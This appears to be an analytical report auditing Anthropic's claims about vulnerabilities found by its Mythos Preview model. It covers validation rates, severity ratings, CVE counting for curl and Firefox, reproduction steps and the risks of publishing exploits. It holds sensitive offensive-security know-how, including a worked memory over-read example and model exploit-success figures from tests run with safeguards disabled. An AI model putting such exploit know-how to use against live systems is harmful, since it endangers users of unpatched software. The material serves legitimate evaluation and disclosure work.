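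If the unchecked candidates held up only half as often as the checked ones, the total would be about 2,480. It would fall below 2,000 only if fewer than about one in five of the unchecked candidates proved serious. So "thousands" was a fairly safe claim in May, provided one accepts the reviewers' severity ratings, but "nearly 3,900" depended on the untested assumption that the unchecked candidates would hold up as often as the checked ones.

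Later results partly support Anthropic. Between May and November the firms reviewed another 4,476 findings and judged 4,283 of them (95.7%) valid, so the early batch did not overstate the share of findings that were real. However, the later batches may have come from better models, and they were not random samples either. They also don't show how many of the flaws were serious, which the 3,900 figure depends on.

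Anthropic did not show this working for a larger number in the same update, the "more than ten thousand" high or critical flaws in the software of its Glasswing partners. It credits this total to the partners in one passage and to the partners and itself in another. It gave a breakdown for only one company, the internet infrastructure provider Cloudflare, which had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic did not give the rate. Readers cannot tell how many of the ten thousand anyone had checked, so the number is best treated as a count of candidates until the partners say otherwise.

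### What a "true positive" includes

The 94.2% true-positive rate on the November dashboard includes any finding that the outside firm judges real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. A maintainer might not fix a vulnerability, for example, because the attack falls outside the project's threat model (the attacks the project undertakes to resist) or because the faulty code hardly ever runs. Anthropic's definition is therefore looser than one that counts only reports telling a maintainer about a new vulnerability worth fixing.

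Anthropic's reason is that the firms finish their work before the maintainers have seen the report, so nobody yet knows what the maintainers will decide. Anthropic also concedes that a firm may sometimes misjudge a finding. It calls the rate only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to become available.

A small test gives an idea of how much the definition of a true positive matters. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up and sends them the model's findings without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that, before the launch, professional testers assessed 97 high and critical findings from an early version, in 48 projects. Only one was invalid, so the true positive rate by the dashboard's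 definition would be 99%. But 11 of the real ones duplicated known issues or other findings, which left 85, or 88% of the 97, that met Anthropic's own criteria for disclosure.

The eleven-point difference is larger than Anthropic's reported share of false alarms for the 6,376. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by splitting the 6,009 valid findings into new flaws, known flaws and flaws that the maintainer declined to fix.

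### Duplicates, withdrawals and "validated" entries

Patrick Garrity has tracked Glasswing's results since April for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 7,349 entries in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, of which Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. (A table in the article lists 1,670 duplicates, but only 1,654 fits the ledger's total.) He found it odd that the true positive rate had risen from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals outnumbered fixes.

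The two facts are compatible. Anthropic's definition counts a duplicate of a real flaw as real, so such duplicates do not lower the rate. The ledger also includes thousands of findings that no firm reviewed, which the rate excludes. Garrity may still be right to suspect that the rate does not account for later corrections, and that suspicion is a good reason not to treat 94.2% as a measure of useful findings.

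He had less support for reading the duplicates as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws first. Anthropic's glossary defines a "duplicate" as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the 1,654 duplicates are cases of double counting. The 419 withdrawals are a mixture of findings that repeated an already known issue, errors that Anthropic retracted, and entries whose details were edited in a way that created a new hash.

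VulnCheck's percentage understates the double counting. VulnCheck divided the duplicates by all 37,966 candidates and got 4.4%. Only findings in the ledger can be labeled duplicates, so the better denominator is the 7,349 findings there, which gives 22.5%.

Most of the duplicates seem to come from the reports that skipped outside review. On 8 October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), but on 2 November the dashboard showed only 3,225. Anthropic says it stopped counting many findings because they duplicated its other findings, and withdrew some others. Adding the 1,654 duplicates to the 3,225 gives 4,879, which is consistent with the October figure. If this is what happened, about a third of the unreviewed reports repeated another report, and maintainers had already received them. Anthropic does not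 say that the total for reviewed reports fell, which suggests that the outside firms had caught most of the repeats before they were sent. Their review was therefore probably saving maintainers a good deal of work.

Infosecurity Magazine also reported that Garrity had found 5,276 ledger entries "validated as real unique vulnerabilities". This is a misreading, because 5,276 is the number left after subtracting duplicates and withdrawals from the 7,349. It consists of 4,866 entries that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 193 it had not yet reported and 217 it had marked as fixed. The reported and fixed entries total 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's 5,087 reports, of which 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check. So around 60% of the 5,276 entries had not been validated by any outside firm. The article also gives the 4,866 as "almost 13%" of the 5,276, but the true share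 is 92%. The 13% comes from dividing by all candidates.

VulnCheck also uses a term loosely when it describes the 7,349 entries as "made public", since most of them show outsiders little more than a hash, a date and a severity rating. Coopersmith had warned in May that Anthropic's term "disclosed" could mislead in a similar way, because it means that the maintainer has received a report, not that the public has.

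### How serious the flaws are

The November dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with the outside firms' ratings for 1,868 findings. Each row below shows how the firms rated the findings that Claude gave a particular rating.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
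| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

Claude and the firms agreed exactly in 88.0% of cases. That is well above chance, since two raters who used the four labels at the same rates without looking at the code would agree about 46% of the time. But most of the agreement comes from the large group of highs. Firms confirmed only 170 of the 302 findings Claude rated critical, or 56%. They moved 110 down to high and 22 to medium or low, and raised only 19 other findings to critical. The firms' ratings therefore give a total of 189 critical flaws, compared with 302 by Claude's.

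Claude rated 1,430 of the findings in the table high or critical, and the firms also rated 1,373 of them (96%) high or critical. In the May update, reviewers agreed with a high or critical rating for only 1,094 of 1,587 valid findings (69%). The model may have improved, but selection is a more likely reason for much of the gap. The table covers only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to severe ones. When a firm downgrades a finding from high to low, Anthropic has less reason to report it, so the disagreement may never appear in the table. The older figure of 69% is therefore probably the better guide to how well the model rates severity.

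Maintainers judged Claude's ratings more harshly than the firms did. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings, and with fewer if they raised any of its lower ratings to that level.

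This is worse than the firms' 69%, but the gap is smaller than the contrast between 88.0% and 51.3% suggests, because the 88.0% measures agreement across all four levels in a selected group. Anthropic's explanation, which is plausible, is that maintainers often apply severity rules specific to their project, which Claude does not have when it rates a finding. It also means that a model's ratings predictably overstate the danger, so a developer that announces thousands of "critical and high" flaws on the model's rating alone should expect maintainers to rate many of them lower.

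It would help to know where they disagree. In June, Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic published severity ratings without the CVSS answers behind them, and in September he found them still missing. With those answers, a reader could see whether Claude tends to exaggerate the damage an attack would do or underestimate how hard the attack is, which would need different remedies.

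### 629 patches or 217

Press coverage of VulnCheck's November article led with 217 fixes, about a third of the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. Both numbers come from Anthropic. The 629 are reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, and the 217 are ledger entries Anthropic has marked as fixed.

Secrecy probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic reveals the project and the type of flaw in the ledger only when the disclosure window closes, usually about 45 days after a patch. Until then, a patched flaw may be listed only as "disclosed". On this reading, the missing 412 patches are among the 4,866 entries listed as reported.

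But the waiting period cannot explain the whole gap. In early September, Garrity found 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. By 2 November, all 421 patches were more than 45 days old, yet the ledger still showed only 217. About 200 patched flaws had gone unmarked for longer than the usual wait. There may be an innocent reason, since Anthropic's policy allows exceptions and the company updates the ledger in occasional batches. Garrity suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough. Anthropic could settle the matter by stating how many patched flaws it is still keeping secret, and why.

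The figure of 629 is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have fixed. It may be too low, because some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic then relies on Claude to notice the change. Garrity's tally of 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic also suggests more than 217 fixes. The figure of 217 is closer to the number of fixes whose details outsiders can examine in the ledger, and a sceptic is entitled to ask for those details.

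In September Garrity identified 18 findings in the ledger that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic doesn't count these as "patched upstream", since its definition requires the patch to come after the report. But they show that maintainers would have fixed some flaws on the waiting list anyway.

### What the maintainers of curl found

curl is an open-source tool for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations by its developers' estimate. Its maintainers have twice published their verdicts on a complete set of Claude's findings, which makes it possible to compare the model's count with theirs.

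In May someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it over curl's code, some 178,000 lines, and sent the project a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the security team spent several hours on these and accepted one, which was of low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model had not classified as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

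Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was mainly marketing, because he saw no sign that it found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools had. He added that AI tools in general find security flaws far better than traditional code analysers do. He acknowledged that the comparison is a little unfair to Mythos, because the earlier tools had led to two to three hundred fixes in the preceding months, so the easier bugs were already gone when Mythos searched the code. Five findings are also too few to estimate a rate with much confidence.

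The second set was larger, with 45 suspected vulnerabilities that OSS Scanner sent to curl on 5 November. The model had rated one medium and the other 44 low. VulnCheck's article gave an interim count four days later. Of the 34 reports curl had published by then, the maintainers had confirmed six as vulnerabilities and decided that 19 were not, with nine still to assess. They had therefore rejected 76% of the 25 they had judged. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that Stenberg had analysed all 34, which would wrongly put the rejection rate at 56%.

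The maintainers' initial verdicts on all 45 reports were harsher. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team had accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, so its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

The same 45 reports therefore yield two very different success rates. The model identified a real problem in 41 of them (91%), close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, and a vulnerability in five (11%). Which rate a firm's review would resemble depends on whether the firm counts real bugs that the project does not consider security issues. Anthropic's definition counts at least some of these bugs, those that are real flaws outside the project's threat model.

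The 11% is not a reliable estimate for Anthropic's other findings, because no firm had reviewed the 45 reports, the model had rated none of them high or critical, and curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs of its kind. The project had also recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability, but that probably explains only part of the result. Earlier in the year, about 43% of all the vulnerability reports that curl received turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of this batch. Stenberg called the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

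Another large project, the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, had a better experience. Help Net Security quoted Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports the library, as saying that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

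curl's maintainers had to do more of the work themselves. Stenberg complained that the reports were far too long, and the proposed patches more often than not needed human effort before the team could use them. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote. The project had asked for the scan and was glad of the fixes, but he thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

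## What a list of CVE identifiers proves

Ottenheimer asked for a verified CVE list because a developer normally can't write one alone. In most cases the maintainer assigns the identifier, and anyone can read the record behind it. Such a list is therefore good evidence that the flaws exist, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous they are or what part a model played. Its length is also a poor guide to how many flaws the model found.

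### Who assigns an identifier, and on what evidence

The CVE Program's current rules took effect on 25 August 2026. Under them, the CNA whose remit best fits the product, usually the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, tells another CNA to assign the identifier. If the flaw is still secret and the maker denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to use the programme's dispute procedure.

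The standard of evidence for assigning a CVE identifier is low. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) needs "reasonable evidence" that the vulnerability exists, and the flaw must be public or likely to become public. A CNA that still can't decide after an honest effort should assign an identifier anyway, so that people have a name for the problem. The record must name an affected product, describe the flaw and its type or cause, and link to at least one public source. The rules don't require a reproduction of the flaw, an exploit, a fix or a severity score.

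An identifier assigned by a product's maker is still good evidence that a flaw is real, because the maker is admitting to a security problem in its own product. An identifier from someone else may carry less weight. Research organisations can also become CNAs and assign identifiers to flaws they found themselves, in products that no other CNA covers. A list should therefore show who assigned each identifier.

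Even an identifier from the software's maker leaves several parts of a capability claim unproven. A CNA can judge a flaw exploitable by reading the code, without a working attack. If the record includes a severity score, it is often the maker's own. According to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, NIST, the American standards agency that runs the NVD, announced in April that it would add its analysis only to records of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in other critical software. For most other flaws, readers can no longer count on a second opinion from NIST.

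The record may also contain no sign that AI was involved, because the rules forbid naming people or tools in the description and the separate credits field is optional.

### Why assigners count differently

The rules recommend a separate identifier for each flaw that can be fixed independently. If a CNA is unsure whether two flaws are independent, it should use one identifier for both. Products that share the same faulty code also share one identifier. CNAs interpret these rules differently.

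The Linux kernel's CNA is among those that assign CVE identifiers most freely. Its documentation explains that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, often in ways nobody notices when fixing it, so the team describes itself as "overly cautious" and assigns an identifier to any fix it considers potentially relevant to security. Critics have accused it of trying to flood the CVE system. An article on the Linux news site LWN rejects this and argues that the team keeps assignments to a minimum, covering only flaws that pose a possible risk. Even under that rule, the team can assign many identifiers, because its documentation treats nearly every kernel bug as a possible risk.

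curl's maintainers are much stricter, as their verdicts on the OSS Scanner reports showed. A model that searched the kernel could therefore collect many more identifiers than an equally good one that searched curl.

Some real flaws never receive an identifier. According to the dashboard text that Coopersmith quoted, Anthropic knew in May of 97 patched flaws from its programme, of which 88 had a CVE or a GHSA. The maintainers had released fixes for the other nine without an advisory. Under the CVE rules, CNAs are also not supposed to assign identifiers to flaws in software that was never publicly available. This probably excludes many of the ten thousand serious flaws that Anthropic attributes to its partners' searches, because large companies run a lot of code that they never release.

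### Firefox 150: three identifiers or 271 bugs

Mozilla released Firefox 150 on 21 April 2026 and announced that the release fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that the official advisory listed more than 40 CVEs but credited only three to Claude. SecurityWeek inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor or did not merit a public CVE.

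The counts of three and 271 are both right, but they refer to different bugs. In the advisory, Mozilla (2026) gave a separate identifier to each flaw reported from outside, including the three credited to Claude (CVE-2026-6746, CVE-2026-6757 and CVE-2026-6758). Anthropic's researchers had reported those three a couple of months earlier. Mozilla's own staff found the 271 by running Mythos Preview in a system they had built, and Mozilla groups the bugs its staff find under a few shared identifiers, or "rollups".

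Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the number of bugs in each rollup:

- CVE-2026-6784 covers 154 bugs.
- CVE-2026-6785 covers 55 bugs.
- CVE-2026-6786 covers 107 bugs.

They add up to 316, 45 more than the 271. Mozilla attributes the difference to its other methods, which include manual inspection, other AI models and fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash). The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* had already explained that the advisory bundled many bugs together.

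Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low, so SecurityWeek's guess about severity was wrong. A high rating means that ordinary use of the browser, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash and generally doesn't build an exploit to check. An attacker would usually also have to combine several such flaws to get through the browser's defences, so the 180 bugs are not 180 separate ways to take over a computer.

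Mozilla counted the flaws that Anthropic reported from outside differently. On 24 February it published 22 identifiers for flaws that Anthropic's researchers had found with Claude, according to a list by VulnCheck. Measured in CVEs, that looks like seven times as much work as the search that found 271 bugs. Mozilla adds that some other browser makers give no identifiers to bugs their own staff find. At those companies, the search that found 271 bugs would have added nothing to the CVE count.

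Readers can't confirm from the advisory that Mythos Preview found the 271 bugs. Its rollup entries credit Mozilla employees and the company's fuzzing team without mentioning Claude, and outsiders can't tell which 271 of the 316 bugs Mythos Preview is supposed to have found. Mozilla did make public a dozen bug reports that it would normally have kept private for several months, though it called the selection "somewhat arbitrary". For the rest, readers have to trust Mozilla. Its account deserves more weight than Anthropic's totals because Mozilla's engineers had to fix every one of these bugs. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

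### One finding, two identifiers

A count of CVE identifiers can also count one finding twice. On Anthropic's dashboard, finding ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 carries both CVE-2026-5398 and CVE-2026-6386. It describes how someone with an ordinary FreeBSD account could gain greater privileges on the machine. Its title names two errors, one in the terminal-handling code and one in the memory-management code. Anthropic seems to have recorded the attack as one finding, while FreeBSD numbered the errors separately, as the CVE rules recommend when each can be fixed on its own.

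Three more findings on the dashboard have two CVEs each, but their titles name only one error. One possible reason is an incomplete fix, since the rules let a CNA assign a new CVE to any vulnerability that remains.

GitHub's advisories (GHSAs) add further overlap. The dashboard lists 733 identifiers (230 CVEs and 503 GHSAs), with a note that one finding may have both. For example, three findings in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP share four CVEs and three GHSAs. The dashboard links each of these GHSAs to all three findings, so a reader can't tell which advisory belongs to which flaw.

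On 2 November the dashboard named 95 CVEs and 63 GHSAs, fewer than a quarter of the 733 identifiers. The rest were still to be revealed, so outsiders could not look them up through the dashboard. The 158 named identifiers belonged to 98 findings, so the full 733 cover at most 673 findings, and perhaps only around 500.

### Finding Anthropic's flaws through the credits

Anthropic had published no list of CVEs in April, so Garrity tried to compile one for VulnCheck by searching every CVE record for the word "Anthropic". He found 75 records. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in other companies' add-ons to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic or people working with it. Of those 40, 28 were for flaws in Firefox, nine in wolfSSL and one each in FreeBSD, OpenSSL and the web server NGINX Plus. He could tie only one, the FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747, directly to Project Glasswing.

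The count of one was too low even then. The wolfSSL certificate flaw was among the 40, but its credit reads "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic" and names no model, so readers couldn't connect it to Mythos Preview until Anthropic did. Garrity also noted that Anthropic had described its showcase flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux without giving CVE numbers.

However, 40 is too high a count of Glasswing's results. Mozilla had published all 28 Firefox flaws by 24 March, two weeks before the programme began. Anthropic also shares credit for the OpenSSL flaw with two researchers at AISLE, one of them Fort. Garrity later wrote that AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw, apparently this one, well before Anthropic reported it.

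By November the tally had grown to 442 CVEs. VulnCheck now also uses GitHub security advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's ledger, and Garrity reads advisories himself to catch flaws that a search would miss. The 442 make up about 0.5% of the 93,450 CVEs published so far in 2026. That percentage is a poor measure of how productive Anthropic's models are, because it depends so much on how CVE assigners count bugs. If Mozilla had given each of its 271 bugs its own CVE and credited Claude, the tally would have been more than 60% higher.

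VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 vulnerabilities. One is CVE-2026-26980, which lets anyone read the database of a site that runs the publishing software Ghost, and the other is CVE-2026-61500. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number is reassuring, but it would also be low if coordinated disclosure had worked and users had installed the fixes in time. It counts only attacks that someone has noticed. It also doesn't test Anthropic's main warning, which was about what attackers could do with a model like Mythos Preview, not with flaws that Anthropic had already helped to fix.

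A search of credits misses flaws without an identifier and those whose record doesn't name the company. For instance, in the Firefox 150 advisory, Mozilla credits CVE-2026-6772, a flaw in Firefox's encryption library NSS, to "sseehra", with no mention of Anthropic or Claude. Anthropic lists the same flaw on its dashboard as its own finding, ANT-2026-1ZNMP148. Garrity can find such cases by checking the ledger, but only after Anthropic has revealed them.

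The same problem affects other AI developers. In the advisory for Firefox 150.0.3, Mozilla (2026) credited a flaw to "OpenAI Preparedness, Bill Demirkapi". The entry names the company and a researcher but no model, so readers cannot tell whether one was used.

Another approach is to ignore credits and look for a rise in the total number of CVEs. VulnCheck has examined the output of the 20 largest assigners, and the research organisation Epoch AI counts CVEs from 21 well-known organisations to keep out unreliable submissions. These counts can reflect AI-found flaws that nobody credited to AI, but they can't show who found the flaws or which model they used. Epoch's 21 organisations include Linux, so its numbers still depend partly on the kernel team's unusual policy.

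### Lists that do not match

VulnCheck's 442 CVEs and Anthropic's 230 are difficult to compare because neither list appears to contain the other. VulnCheck's tally includes the 28 early Firefox flaws, which are not among the CVEs that Anthropic names on its dashboard. Anthropic's total includes 135 CVEs that it has not yet named. VulnCheck may have counted some of those anyway, since a maintainer can publish a CVE record while Anthropic still keeps its finding secret.

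Anthropic's lists have not always matched each other either. In September Garrity counted 70 CVEs in the list of CVEs but 82 in the main ledger, and 49 GHSAs in the list of GHSAs but 77 in the ledger. Part of the gap could be harmless, because an advisory linked to three findings, like those for FreeRDP, would appear once in a list of advisories but three times in a ledger of findings. Garrity also complained that none of these lists added up to the 421 patches Anthropic reported, but there is no reason they should, since some patched flaws have no identifier and others have several.

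Garrity's complaints in June were stronger. He found that the ledger listed CVE identifiers for only 14 of the flaws it disclosed, although all of them had one. The ledger also left out the FreeBSD flaw, the only one the launch material identified by CVE number. Anthropic has since added that flaw.

Anthropic's own finding numbers don't solve the matching problem, because a flaw's number can change. The ledger listed the Ghost flaw as ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR in June, and the dashboard listed it as ANT-2026-69D8H6RP in November. The CVE was the same in both, but someone comparing the two versions by finding number alone could count the flaw twice.

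### What each row should contain

Most of these problems would disappear if a report gave each separately fixable flaw its own row and made the CVE identifier one of several columns. The 316 Firefox bugs would then take up 316 rows, and a flaw fixed without an advisory would still get a row. The table below shows the columns, filled in for the wolfSSL certificate flaw from public information.

| Column | What it lets a reader check | Entry for the wolfSSL flaw |
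|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and assigner | Whether the public record exists and who accepted the flaw | CVE-2026-5194, assigned by wolfSSL; GHSA-f5h9-5q52-qrx7; Anthropic's ANT-2026-7DG11TPA |
| Project | Whose software is at fault | wolfSSL |
| Affected versions | Whether a user was exposed | Releases before 5.9.1 that the CVE record lists |
| Fixing change | What the error was, even without a CVE | Code change linked in the CVE record, released in 5.9.1 |
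| Severity, CVSS factors and assessor | Why the score is high, and in whose opinion | 9.3, critical, by wolfSSL: attack over a network, not complex, victim need not act |
| Dates (all 2026) | Whether the report came before the fix | Found, reported and acknowledged 26 March; fixed 8 April; CVE record 9 April; technical report 2 June |
| Model version | Which model deserves the credit | Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic; no model in the CVE credit |
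| Human role | How much people contributed | Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic credited, without a description of his part |
| Maintainer's verdict | Whether the maintainer agrees that it is a vulnerability | Accepted as critical and fixed |

The entries for the model and the human role are the weakest. "Mythos Preview" is not an exact version, since Anthropic also used an early snapshot of the model, according to the dashboard. The credit to Carlini would look the same whether he had started a program and read its output or had spent a week working on the flaw. Only Anthropic can fill these gaps, because neither wolfSSL nor the CVE Program has the information.

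If a report named who assessed each flaw's severity, readers could see disagreements that don't appear in a list of CVE identifiers. Mozilla's advisory lists the NSS flaw as moderate, for example, while Anthropic's dashboard lists it as high.

The list also has to include the findings that maintainers rejected. If Anthropic published only the five OSS Scanner findings that curl accepted as vulnerabilities, every row could be correct and the list would still omit the other 40.

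## Reproduction steps: what they contain and the risk of publishing them

Reproduction steps let readers trigger a flaw themselves, so they don't have to take the maintainer's word that it is real. Once published, the steps can also help attackers target users who haven't installed the fix. A developer can reduce that risk by choosing what to publish and when, but it first has to know which details a sceptic needs and which mainly help an attacker.

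### What another person needs

Suppose a server runs a program called Echo, which repeats words. A user sends a word and states its length, and Echo sends back that many characters from its memory. Version 1.2 doesn't check the stated length. If someone sends "cat" and claims it has 13 characters, Echo returns "cat" plus the next ten characters in memory, which may belong to somebody else. Version 1.3 rejects a length that doesn't match the word.

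| What to record | Entry for Echo | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact code version | Version 1.2, with the identifier of its last code change | The tester runs a copy that never had the flaw |
| Build settings | Standard compiler settings, no debugging tools | Another build arranges memory differently and hides the flaw |
| Environment | 64-bit Linux, default configuration, a second user whose test password is BLUE HERON | The flaw needs a setting that the finder forgot to mention |
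| Input | The word "cat" with a stated length of 13 | The tester has to rediscover the flaw |
| Expected result | The reply "catBLUE HERON" | The tester mistakes some other fault for this one |
| Check on the fixed version | Version 1.3 refuses the same request | The tester has triggered a different flaw, or the fix doesn't work |

Finders can easily forget the last row, because they usually write their report before a fix exists. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that included this check, using flaws already fixed in Firefox. The grading program ran each input on the browser's JavaScript engine from before and after the fix, and counted a success only if the old engine crashed and the new one did not. Running the input again on the fixed version can also expose a bad fix. According to Akamai's page listing researcher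 Maor Dahan's work, an incomplete patch for a flaw that the hacking group APT28 had used left a new flaw, CVE-2026-32202.

The build matters most for memory errors. In October 2026 the security company Imperva demonstrated an attack on Node.js, software that runs many web servers, and named the exact target, the official 24.22.0 image for Linux on arm64 processors (The Hacker News, *Researchers Demonstrate Node2Shell RCE Exploit on Node.js Build Using Crafted Brotli Data*, 2026). Another security company, Hacktron, explains in *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* that a proof of concept for a recent flaw in PHP, a language behind many websites, rarely works on a second target, because the memory layout depends on the build, the extensions and the application. A tester who fails to reproduce the flaw on a different build has therefore learned little about whether it is real.

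Some reproduction steps must also state how long to keep trying, because a tester who stops too early might conclude that the report is false. Anthropic found a flaw in the Linux kernel, CVE-2026-98432, that appears only when one processor core frees memory while another is still reading it. Anthropic's test attack took 48 minutes of repeated attempts to get its first result, according to IT-Administrator's *Kernel-Lücke*.

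For each finding in its disclosure ledger, Anthropic seals a document that includes the targeted code change, the location of the error, the reproduction steps and a fingerprint of the proof-of-concept file. The document has no separate fields for build settings, environment or the result on the fixed version, so a reader learns these only if the reproduction steps include them. It also omits the proof-of-concept file, and a reader can't use the fingerprint without a copy of that file.

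### A crash, a security effect and a working attack

A finder could demonstrate the flaw in Echo at three levels. The easiest to show is a crash. If someone states a length of one million, Echo reads past the end of its memory and stops. This proves that the program mishandles the input. If the program is a server, the crash may also prove a vulnerability, because other users lose the service. But a crash in a drawing program on the finder's laptop may harm nobody else.

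The request for 13 characters demonstrates a security effect, because Echo reveals a password it should have protected. That is enough to show that the flaw is a vulnerability, but not how easily an outsider could use it, because the tester planted the password and knew where to look. To show how easily it could be used, the finder needs a working attack, in which someone without an account extracts a real password from a normal installation and logs in with it. Even a working attack proves the danger only for the configuration the finder tested.

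Xiao and colleagues measured how often models get from a crash to an exploit. They gave each model the patch for a known flaw and asked it first for an input that triggered the flaw, then for an exploit. Each model had three attempts per flaw at each stage. One of the models was Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sells publicly, but the team switched off its safeguards for the test.

| Model and target | Known flaws | Crashes | Working exploits |
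|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Firefox | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8, Firefox | 18 | 11 | 2 |
| Mythos Preview, Windows | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8, Windows | 21 | 15 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 nearly matched Mythos Preview on crashes but fell far behind on exploits. A developer that counts crashes therefore makes a much weaker claim about its model than one that counts exploits.

Each report also needs to define "exploit". For Firefox, the model had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code shouldn't be able to reach, and the exploit had to work only on the unpatched version. Using a random secret was a good precaution, because the model could not have written the expected answer in advance. But as in the test that produced the 181 Firefox exploits, the target was only the JavaScript engine, not the full browser. The Windows test was closer to real conditions. The model started with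 an ordinary account on a live copy of Windows Server 2025 and had to gain full control. The graders then rebuilt its program and ran it again on a fresh machine.

Higher levels of proof also save reviewers work. According to The Decoder's *Cloudflare says Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds exploit chains*, Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories. Its security chief, Grant Bourzikas, said earlier models had found similar individual bugs but had not shown whether they could be exploited. Mythos Preview wrote, compiled and ran code to test this. Cloudflare also found Mythos Preview's reproduction steps clearer.

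### How often others can repeat a reported flaw

Vulnerabilities have long been hard to reproduce from public reports. For *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities* (USENIX Security, 2018), Mu, Cuevas, Yang and colleagues had security analysts spend 3,600 hours trying to reproduce 368 reported vulnerabilities. A single report usually left out too much for an analyst to succeed. Analysts did better after gathering details from other sources, but often had to guess what was missing.

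Language models have since taken over some of this work. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah et al., 2025) describes a group of model-driven agents that start from a CVE record, collect related material, rebuild the faulty software and produce an exploit that a program can check. The agents succeeded with 428 of 841 recent CVEs (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 each.

Mythos Preview did better in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, triggering 78% of the Firefox flaws and 86% of the Windows ones. However, the model received both versions of the software and a comparison of the two, so it could skip much of the work the 2025 agents had to do. The samples were also small, and the team chose types of flaw that a program could grade easily.

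A model's results vary from run to run, even with the same material. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the Firefox crash test 50 times per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on only one.

These rates suggest that the results of an outside check of an AI developer's findings should be interpreted according to what the checkers were given. If they had only the CVE records, a failure rate of one half would be unremarkable, since the 2025 agents failed about that often on flaws already in the catalogue. The same rate would cast doubt on the findings if the checkers had full reproduction steps and the proof-of-concept files.

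### What attackers gain

One fear is that published steps arm attackers. The clearest recent figures concern Artifactory, a product by the company JFrog in which businesses store the software they build. JFrog disclosed a flaw on 28 August 2026 that let an outsider take administrator rights. Fastly, which sells protection against such attacks, counted the attempts across its network in Fastly's *CVE-2026-82329*:

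| Date | Event | Attempts seen |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | JFrog discloses the flaw | None |
| 29–30 August | | Single digits |
| 31 August | | About 75,000, mostly from security-testing services |
| 1 September | A public exploit appears | About 171,000 |
| 2 September | | About 406,000 |

Fastly attributes the surge to the public exploit, and the timing fits. But the count had already jumped the day before, and nobody can say how far it would have risen without the exploit. The figures also measure attempts, most of which may have hit systems that were already safe. They suggest that a ready-made exploit leads to more attacks, but are weaker evidence that it leads to more break-ins.

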